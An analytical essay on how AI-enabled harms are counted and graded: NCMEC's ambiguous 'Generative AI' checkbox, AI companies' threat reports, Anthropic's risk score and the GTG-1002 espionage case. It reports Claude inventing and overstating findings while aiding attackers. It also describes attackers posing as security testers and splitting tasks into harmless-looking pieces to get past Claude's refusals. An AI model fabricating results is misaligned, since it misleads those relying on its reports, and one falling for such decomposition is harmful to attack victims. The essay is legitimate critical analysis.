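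Six of the 12 accounts concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites describing a wider pattern. Two of the composites produced nearly all of the increase. One reported an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77, but excluding composites and duplicates leaves one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The raw totals therefore reflect a change in what journalists wrote about.

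### Why misuse often ends up unclassifiable

The framework gives its firmest result for driverless cars, where nobody is trying to avoid detection. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the number in the study rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from more than nine to fewer than six per million miles. The formula gives "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent.

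Fraudsters do not publish how many scams they attempt, and people rarely report attempts that failed. For investment scams that use deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues think that both harm and exposure probably rose between 2024 and 2025, but they can't establish which rose faster. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, the available data conflict. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the fall is noise, partly from changes in which organisations contributed data. They label both cases "unclassifiable".

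Changes in what people report can distort shares as well as totals. According to MIT, whose tracker grades the AI Incident Database's records, the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud may have become a larger part of AI harm, but the people who submit articles may also have become more interested in it. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary and that trends in the data are only indicative.

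### A checkbox on a child-protection form

A count of reports can mislead when nobody has settled what it counts, as NCMEC's CyberTipline shows. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million reports, more than three-quarters of them from five companies. Reporting habits vary between companies, and one company's habits can change the national total. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported that NCMEC had criticised the chat platform Discord for over-reporting, because it flagged images of adults and of animal abuse, and for under-reporting, because its genuine reports often lacked locations or account details.

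The reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". The technical documentation says this label means that a file "contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, based on interviews that she and her Stanford colleagues held with NCMEC and with companies, reports that companies used the label more loosely. A tick could mean that a user had generated a new image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI tool. It could also mean that the company had found a known image in data gathered for training a model. Companies could explain which they meant in a free-text field, but they did not have to.

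In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and OpenAI, the second-largest source, had sent 75,000. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A day later the newspaper added what Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes as a minor correction. The newspaper explained that the figure included attempts to create material as well as finished material, but this was still a poor description of what Amazon had sent.

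In its own blog post that autumn, NCMEC called the numbers an "alarming increase" and a "wake-up call". Pfefferkorn considers the post more carefully worded than the newspaper article, but the post did not break down the total or warn that the box had several meanings.

A press release for a Senate bill then repeated the mistake. It cited the New York Times article and attributed to NCMEC the claim that "AI-generated material has proliferated at an alarming rate in the past year". The bill was about keeping abuse material out of AI training data, which is where Amazon had been looking, so an accurate account of the reports would have been more relevant to it than the inaccurate one. Techdirt also says that resources were allocated based on the numbers, but it gives no example, so the press release is the best evidence of the error's political effect.

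### What Amazon had sent

A Bloomberg investigation corrected this in January 2026, and also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Before using material from outside sources, including the public web, to train AI models, Amazon had been scanning it with an automatic tool that compared the files with a database of known images of real victims. Amazon removed and reported anything that seemed to match, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78 per cent of the 485,000 reports were therefore not about AI-generated material, the subject of the headline.

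The spokesperson also said that Amazon had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. Amazon has since published the results of a human review of its 1,098,047 training-data reports for 2025. It confirmed 4,376 (0.4 per cent) as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. If the same rate applied to the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned abuse material of any kind.

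That result limits where one of the framework's assumptions applies. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower bound on harm, reasoning that the true number can't be smaller than the number on record. This is reasonable for news databases, which miss most cases, but it fails for automated tips that nobody has checked.

Amazon's reports also contained almost nothing that the police could use. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had made clear to Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". Amazon replied that it did not have the missing details because of how it sourced the data. The company helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which makes it harder to understand why the public misunderstanding lasted six months. Amazon's AI unit averaged 84 reports a day in 2024 and was sending more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. Pfefferkorn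 asks, without answering, whether NCMEC failed to find out why the number had risen or Amazon refused to tell it.

NCMEC promptly answered her letter, saying it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul of its reporting systems that would allow more detailed reports. But companies decide almost entirely what to include, so even with a better form, the quality of reports would depend on the information companies chose to give. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash, the digital fingerprint used for matching, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. A clearer form would have let Amazon say what it had found, but Amazon could also have explained itself in one sentence of free text. NCMEC has since noted significant improvements in Amazon's reports in early 2026.

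### What remains after the correction

In March 2026 NCMEC published its first breakdown of the AI-related reports for 2025. The same figures appeared on an earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page. After Amazon's retraction, the later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives a much lower total:

| Type of report | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AI unit, no actionable information | 1.1 million | Removed |
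| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate such material | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
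| Some link to AI, role unknown | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Published total | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

In the first version, the categories other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, but the total minus Amazon's reports is about 400,000. The later version closes that gap by raising the number of reports in which AI's role is unknown. By the newer figures, NCMEC can't say how AI was involved in about half of the reports.

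The largest category with a known role, 145,000 reports in which a user put an abuse file through an AI tool without a text prompt, is also hard to interpret. NCMEC describes this in one place as altering or manipulating files and in another as engaging with or altering them. Its annual report gives a figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material, which matches the sum of this category and the two above it. Uploading abuse material is serious whatever the user's intent, but without a prompt it may be unclear whether the user was trying to make a new image. The firm minimum for people caught with AI-generated material is therefore 7,000 reports. The total could be much larger, depending on how one interprets the uploads.

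In November 2026 Childlight, a child-safety research institute, compared the cleaned-up total of 400,000 reports in 2025 with 4,700 in 2023 and found a rise of more than 8,400 per cent. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) put the percentage in its title. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explained that reports do not correspond to unique victims or images, and included Childlight's caution that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

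The arithmetic is right, but 2023 is a poor baseline because NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports only that January and added the option of flagging a file as AI-generated in October. Part of the rise must come from companies learning to use the new label. The 2024 total of 67,000 could also contain the same kind of false positives that NCMEC has removed from the 2025 count, if the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI unit filed in 2024 carried the AI label.

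### Too few flags as well as too many

The same reporting system also missed many AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged just over 11,000. An analyst who relied on the companies' flags would have found about one file for every 14 that the staff identified.

The staff's figure is better evidence that the material exists, because people had assessed the files. It doesn't measure a trend, since NCMEC doesn't break it down by year, and it counts files, which may include many images of one child. But it shows that some reactions to the January correction went too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were "very low-volume". McNulty had told Bloomberg that, Amazon aside, AI-related reports came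 in "really, really small volumes". Removing Amazon's reports took away the main evidence for a surge in the first half of 2025, but it did not show that there was little AI-generated abuse material.

Some of the harm is well documented. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators identified as direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Other offenders blackmail children they have never met. When a child refuses to send a nude picture, the offender makes a fake one and threatens to spread it. Classmates use "nudify" apps on each other's photographs. Offenders also alter old images of abuse, which victimises the same children again. In Britain, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, hundreds of under-18s who reported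 sexual images of themselves said that someone had faked or manipulated the images, though not necessarily with AI.

These cases are better evidence of severity than the 400,000 reports, because an official can establish what happened to an identified child. A report may concern one image, a thousand images or a mistake. Neither source shows how much AI contributed to the harm. An offender with access to a child might have abused that child without AI, while a classmate who couldn't edit photographs might have done nothing without it.

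The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images, counts the images it finds instead of the tips it receives. IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The headline's 40 per cent compares six months with twelve, and at the same pace the 2026 total would be 2.8 times the 2025 total. The IWF's count avoids the problem of the ambiguous checkbox, but it still depends on where and how hard the IWF looks.

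## How AI companies grade misuse of their own models

NCMEC couldn't tell from a ticked box how a person had used AI, but the company that ticked it could often have checked. A company that runs a chatbot can see what a user typed and uploaded, what the model answered, and which other programs the model operated for them. It can also link accounts through payment details, internet addresses and working hours. Some companies publish threat reports that describe a selection of the malicious activity they find on their services.

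An AI company's records of how people use its models can show details of misuse that a bank or a newspaper would rarely see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, whose workers had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim, including the sum they hoped to extract in a final payment. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

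The companies know much less about the victims. OpenAI thinks the Cambodian network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed. It couldn't verify their claims, and scammers who report to a supervisor have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it can't see what happens after an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion) goes live.

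Each company can also see only how its own models are used. One platform that Anthropic investigated served dozens of life scientists, and its developer added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse. Anthropic's logs for such a user might contain only a refusal, with the answer recorded in the competitor's logs.

OpenAI rarely sees what happens without its model's help, but it did in one case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. The posts OpenAI could find drew almost no attention. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, though ChatGPT's help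 might have made it more effective. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI could easily have recorded the case as a prevented harm.

### Anthropic's risk score

In June 2026 Anthropic published the AI Risk Enablement Score, a method for scoring people who misuse Claude for cyberattacks (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The total places each actor in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

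Security analysts traditionally multiply the components of risk, reasoning that an attack fails if any essential ingredient is missing. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, because they want to know which actors deserve defenders' attention and want the score to stay useful when one component is absent or unknown.

One of their examples is an actor who clearly means harm and uses Claude to build working malware, but who has no known victim. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each component runs from 0 to 1 and that all three count equally. The two rules then give these scores out of 100:

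| Case | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Middling on everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Large theft, AI contributed nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 60 | 0 |

Multiplication puts the malware developer at the bottom of the list, which is wrong if the aim is to catch people before they attack. Addition puts the developer above the middling case, but it also gives a score of 60 to a thief who got nothing useful from the model. An official considering a rule about AI would want to treat the developer and the thief very differently, but neither method's total distinguishes them. The official could tell them apart if the company published the three components alongside the total.

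The case against multiplication also depends on how the grader scores impact. Multiplication gives the malware developer a zero only if the grader treats "no known victim" as "no possible harm". Guru and colleagues allow graders to count potential impact, which is high for working malware. If the grader scored the developer's potential impact at 0.8, multiplication would give about 65 and addition about 87.

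Their other example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous attack tool while experimenting. This is a hazard rather than misuse because nobody intended harm, but an additive score would still flag it. Flagging it makes sense for a security team, but it means that a high score doesn't establish that anyone intended or suffered harm, or that an attack would have worked. Guru and colleagues accept that the scores don't predict success and describe them as measures of how concerning a case is.

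### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and recorded 13,873 observations. That is about 17 per account, so the total is not a count of attacks. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

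Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic banned for this kind of activity, selecting ones with records detailed enough to classify. The sample therefore can't show what share of all malicious users were high-risk, and a change in shares can't support Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

Better detection could produce a rise like this by itself. Suppose 200 low-risk accounts and 100 higher-risk ones enter the sample in the first half of the year. In the second half, attackers behave exactly as before, but improved detection catches 250 higher-risk accounts, while the low-risk count stays at 200. The higher-risk share goes from 33 to 56 per cent. Detection would therefore explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones.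 That improvement would be large, but not absurd for a company working on exactly this problem.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. As evidence of a real change, they note that requests to build attack tools and write phishing messages became less common, while requests implying that the attacker was already inside a network became more common. This pattern fits a shift towards riskier behaviour, but it comes from the same selected accounts, so better detection of live intrusions would also produce it. Claude also improved during the year, and a more capable model could create a real increase in risk by contributing more to an attack by someone whose skills and aims had not changed.

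The finding that most of the misuse in the sample was preparation may be the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two halves. Of the 832 accounts, 69 per cent used Claude to develop attack tools and other capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

### Efficiency and uplift

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given cyberattackers new offensive capabilities. In one case, Chinese-language operators mostly wanted "incremental efficiency" in work they already did, such as writing phishing emails and fixing their tools. In another, OpenAI found nothing the models provided that the attackers couldn't have obtained from public sources.

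A finding that a model gave its users no new capability doesn't rule out uplift. Someone who could already write convincing emails may defraud more people if a model lets them send ten times as many. OpenAI didn't estimate how many more emails the operators sent, or how many more victims they reached, because of ChatGPT.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, attempts to measure uplift. It defines uplift as the boost in capability from AI, or how much more harm AI caused than would have occurred without it, and breaks it down into speed, scale and depth. The two parts of this definition can give different results, because malware built with AI is a boost in capability but causes no harm if nobody uses it.

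The cyber cases contain the most evidence about speed and scale. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another intruder collected access credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, did nearly all the work. A lone political activist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Depth is harder to define, but it seems to cover how far an attacker can get into a target and how much specialist work they can take on.

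These figures are impressive, but they describe only what happened with AI. Anthropic usually doesn't assess what the same people could have done with other tools, beyond judging that the work would recently have required many skilled people. That is easy to believe for the lone activist, but a state espionage service already has a large staff, so AI may have saved it labour without adding many victims. Measuring the difference AI made would require a controlled trial or a comparison with similar attackers who lacked the model.

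Anthropic grades influence operations that use its models by how far they spread, and describes AI's contribution separately, usually in terms of staffing. It thinks the model let one employee of a Russian state outlet produce far more than they could alone, and let Iranian officials do without a planning office. In a Kenyan case, the operators had already decided on their political messages, and the model mainly helped them produce more text and sound natural. These descriptions are useful, but they don't estimate how many more people the operations reached or persuaded because of AI.

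Anthropic gives a clear grade of uplift for only one of the five biological cases. In that case, a researcher spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weaker models to plan work on bird flu. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical, partly because those models can't do expert-level biology. In another case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. That case matters more for judging current models, but Anthropic gives it no comparable grade. Anthropic also doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm, so an official shouldn't count the five cases as confirmed misuse.

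A reader therefore can't use the report to decide whether AI added more to hacking, propaganda or biology. Its cases also can't be treated as average, since Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. In most of the cyber operations the report describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, which was unusual in the sample of 832 accounts. The report and the sample cover different periods, and attackers may have changed how they use AI, but selecting the most notable and novel cases would produce a gap like this anyway.

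CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes that caveat near the top, which is good practice. But the article says that a Russian-aligned campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. Anthropic had written that the attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, including those that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance.

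"Efficiency without new capability" was a fair description of what OpenAI had found by October 2025, but the cases from the following September show that it is no longer a safe summary of AI-assisted hacking in general. One Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. The lone activist used a previously undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites. Anthropic still maintains that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. That is consistent with these cases if exploiting a new flaw in a familiar way doesn't count as a novel technique, though the distinction makes no practical difference to the owner of a hacked website.

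Other companies can sometimes confirm that an attack took place. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of theft that Anthropic attributes to the Russian-aligned group, which used compromised hotel networks to reach its targets. That makes Anthropic's account of the attacks more credible, but Anthropic's own logs remain the main evidence of how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic also warns against using autonomy as a measure of harm. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reports, so ranking cases by how much the AI did alone would put some of the worst near the bottom.

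### The Breakout Scale

For influence operations, both companies use a scale that measures how far an operation spreads. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, wanted researchers to be able to compare operations as they found them, using evidence that others could check. Researchers rarely know what an operation's organisers were trying to achieve, so the scale relies on where the content went:

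| Category | What the operation does | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform | Posts praising a Kenyan minister (Anthropic) |
| 2 | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) |
| 3 | Spreads through several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", at the top of the category (OpenAI) |
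| 4 | Gets mainstream media to amplify it | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell", both at the low end (OpenAI) |
| 5 | Gets celebrities, candidates or other prominent people to amplify it | None in either report |
| 6 | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None in either report |

An operation in a higher category doesn't necessarily have a bigger audience. Trolling Stone defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news outlets ran its articles. No Bell placed articles critical of the West on African news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. Fish Food supplied content to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It ranks below the other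 two because OpenAI didn't see mainstream outlets pick up its content.

One Fish Food user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since one prompt had produced all the posts, OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI added nothing. Testing that would require comparing the AI's posts with ones a person wrote for the same accounts, and counting the hours saved.

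The scale works less well for operations that don't seek a large audience. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. They also built profiles of people inside Iran that included arrest histories. Anthropic put the operation in Category 2, which is fair for its spread but reflects little of the danger to people whose arrest histories could be used against them. By contrast, a call for violence qualifies for Category 6 under the published definition even if hardly anyone reads it.

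In April 2025, Anthropic said that operations built on relationships needed new measures. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites that statement and proposes a framework that accounts for individual conversations with AI and for how well fake personas blend into a community. SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations* (2026) goes further and argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. By that standard, every category below 6 measures only a step towards an effect, and even a policy response might have happened without the operation.

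The Breakout Scale also has no way of grading harassment that does serious harm to a small number of people. OpenAI gave no category to the wider Chinese programme behind the campaign against Takaichi. The user called the programme "cyber special operations" and said that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. The programme looks like a failure on reach alone, but the user also described forged documents, threats to dissidents' families, and critics who gave up posting. Those claims are hard to verify, but if they are true, the programme did this kind of harm.

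### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most disputed case in these reports is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

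The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software then split the campaign into small tasks, each of which looked harmless, and passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude searched for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it found. The attackers chose the targets and decided when to break in, which passwords to use and what to steal.

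Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work, and that humans supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. It bases these estimates on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak, requests arrived several times a second, too fast for anyone to type. That speed is good evidence of automation, but calculating a percentage also requires a rule for counting work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time would be between 1 and 14 per cent. If an analyst counted only the major decisions, the human share would be close to 100 per cent.

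The share of the work that a model does also doesn't measure uplift. Hackers have long used software that does most of the repetitive work, but people don't usually credit that software with 90 per cent of a theft. Anthropic told the press that a human team would have needed vast amounts of time to do what Claude did, but the more relevant comparison is with a human team that uses ordinary automated tools.

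Some of the work was also worthless, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Figures for AI's share of the work include the effort that went into these errors unless someone subtracts it.

Later accounts soon began to drop the qualifications. A day after the disclosure, Fortune (2025) wrote that AI had executed 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the attack, omitting the word "tactical". Anthropic's own later wording was also stronger in one respect. In November it had named technology corporations and government agencies among the confirmed victims, but in June 2026 Guru and colleagues wrote that the group had compromised government and "critical infrastructure" targets. They also gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. That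 may be right for a score meant to direct defenders' attention, but a reader could easily take it as a measure of damage, when Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions and published no estimate of the victims' losses.

### The critics and the later evidence

Security specialists objected almost immediately. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether older methods would have worked better. Anthropic's report did not answer this counterfactual question. The article compared AI to hacking toolkits that have been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. One of its sources, Dan Tentler, refused to believe that attackers could get models to perform so reliably when everyone else struggled with refusals and errors.

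The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without these traces, defenders can't tell whether the same campaign also hit their organisations. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account either. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic didn't answer its requests for technical information. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity published a month earlier, which included such details about another group that used AI.

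Some points favour Anthropic. It says it notified affected organisations where appropriate and shared information with the authorities, so the people who most needed the details may have received them privately. The attackers also relied on common tools, which Kevin Beaumont, one of the harshest critics, thought existing defences would probably detect. This suggests that a list of tools would have added little. But a list of the attackers' internet addresses could still have helped, and it would have given outsiders something to check.

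Murray's position is more moderate than most. He finds the claims unsurprising because breaking into a network involves many tasks that resemble programming, which Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, does well. He thinks the model's false findings may explain the low success rate. But he warns that it would be foolish to assume AI-assisted hacking will stay weak.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue of attack techniques that Anthropic used for its risk score, and later added an entry for the campaign. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* matches what the attackers did to more than 20 standard techniques. It adds little to Anthropic's account, which it follows closely, and it cites the same single reference for every technique, so an official who cites both MITRE and Anthropic is relying on one source. The entry does describe the group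 more cautiously, as a "likely" China-linked actor.

The cases from September 2026 are better evidence. Anthropic says the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also published internet addresses and other indicators for several of the cyber cases, which partly answers the earlier complaint. Tentler's doubt that attackers could get models to do this kind of work now seems misplaced. The later cases make it more plausible that Claude ran most of the 2025 campaign's routine work, but they don't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent or show that the group stole more than it would have otherwise.

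US senator Chris Murphy raised the campaign in the debate about regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

For that debate, the percentage matters less than what the group would have used instead. The attackers used Claude, a commercial model whose maker could detect and ban them. If a freely available model would have served them equally well, banning them achieved little, and the case for controls on open models is stronger. But if Claude was much better, controls on open models would not have prevented this campaign. A security researcher known as The Grugq jokingly asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China's were so good, which is also a fair question. The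 group may have chosen Claude because it was better, because it was convenient, or because American traffic looked less suspicious, and Anthropic's report doesn't establish which.

### What the companies stand to gain or lose

As LeCun's accusation suggests, AI companies have an incentive to publish frightening reports. Such a report makes a model look powerful, attracts attention and can support rules that a large company can afford to follow more easily than its rivals. Anthropic also used the GTG-1002 report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence, a market it serves. LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for a company that released open models. These interests are reasons to check the claims on both sides, but they aren't evidence that the claims are false.

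The September report's seven areas of harm include biological misuse, weapons development and "illicit distillation", which is the large-scale, unauthorised copying of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic argues that the copies lack its safeguards, which would make distillation a public danger. Distillation also directly threatens Anthropic's business. Google and OpenAI have reported similar activity and, in the same week, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of it, as CyberScoop noted. The agencies' accusation gives Anthropic's claim stronger support, because Google and OpenAI share Anthropic's commercial interest. An official could still reasonably grade the commercial loss and the danger to the public separately.

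Companies also have reasons to play misuse down. A report of serious harm may lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. OpenAI's statement that its models gave attackers nothing new is convenient for OpenAI, just as Anthropic's talk of a fundamental shift is convenient for Anthropic. In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it. That may be true, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of harm. One successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save, and the count may omit scammers OpenAI hasn't detected.

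Both companies can describe only the misuse they caught, and their threat reports naturally present each case as a success for the people who caught it. Admissions of failure deserve more weight, because the company had little to gain from them. Anthropic disclosed that its own model had made up findings, that a banned operator was back within days, and that its safeguards had failed in some of the surveillance cases. In one of these, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the finished system, which runs on local computers with other models.

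## Claims by security vendors, think tanks and the press

Security firms, think tanks and journalists have to infer AI's part in an attack from indirect signs because, unlike the company that runs the chatbot, they can't read a criminal's conversations with it. A security firm sees the files attackers leave behind and some of what happens on its customers' computers. Think tanks and journalists mostly work from what other people have published.

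Some of those signs of AI use are weak. The Slovak security firm ESET (2025) suspected AI in one family of investment scams because the comments in the scammers' web code contained odd symbols, and in a set of decoy documents because they contained phrasing that people rarely use. ESET concedes that it is hard to tell which attacks "can or should be considered AI powered", since attackers of every type now use AI to some degree.

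### Counting groups instead of attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security, examined 2,811 attacks with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It attributed 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83 per cent, to "threat actors utilizing AI", an uncertain category.

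They don't describe checking whether each attack used AI. The 2,272 is the sum of all the attacks they recorded in 2024 for eight criminal groups, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74. If they believed that a group used AI, they counted all of its attacks. A gang that carried out 800 attacks and used a chatbot to translate 20 of its ransom notes would therefore add 800 to the total.

The figure of 2,811 matches the 2024 total for ten groups in another of the paper's tables, so it isn't a count of all ransomware attacks either. The ten are the same eight groups plus Play and Medusa. That table presents all ten as "AI-associated", which would make the share 100 per cent. The 80.83 per cent is therefore the eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten, and it doesn't depend on whether any of the eight used AI.

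The evidence about the groups is also thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". They used this prediction to classify attacks from 2024. For four other groups they cite general overviews from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The evidence for FunkSec is better, because several researchers have concluded that a language model helped to write its software. Its 74 attacks are 2.6 per cent of the 2,811. That share shows how much of the headline figure depends on the weaker attributions, but it isn't a sound estimate of AI-assisted ransomware, since other gangs may have used AI without anyone noticing.

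Siegel and colleagues also use "AI" very loosely. They list WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. They say the malware families Emotet and Ryuk have "AI-like features" because they spread quickly. But software can copy itself between machines or look for valuable files by following fixed rules, without AI.

The wording became stronger within the paper and as the figure spread. The statistics section refers to groups that use AI, but in the summary AI "drives" 80 per cent of attacks. An MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and called the data comprehensive.

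### The critics and the authors' reply

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, objected that the paper described almost every major one as using AI, which he said was untrue and unsupported by evidence. He also pointed out that Emotet had been defunct for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the method.

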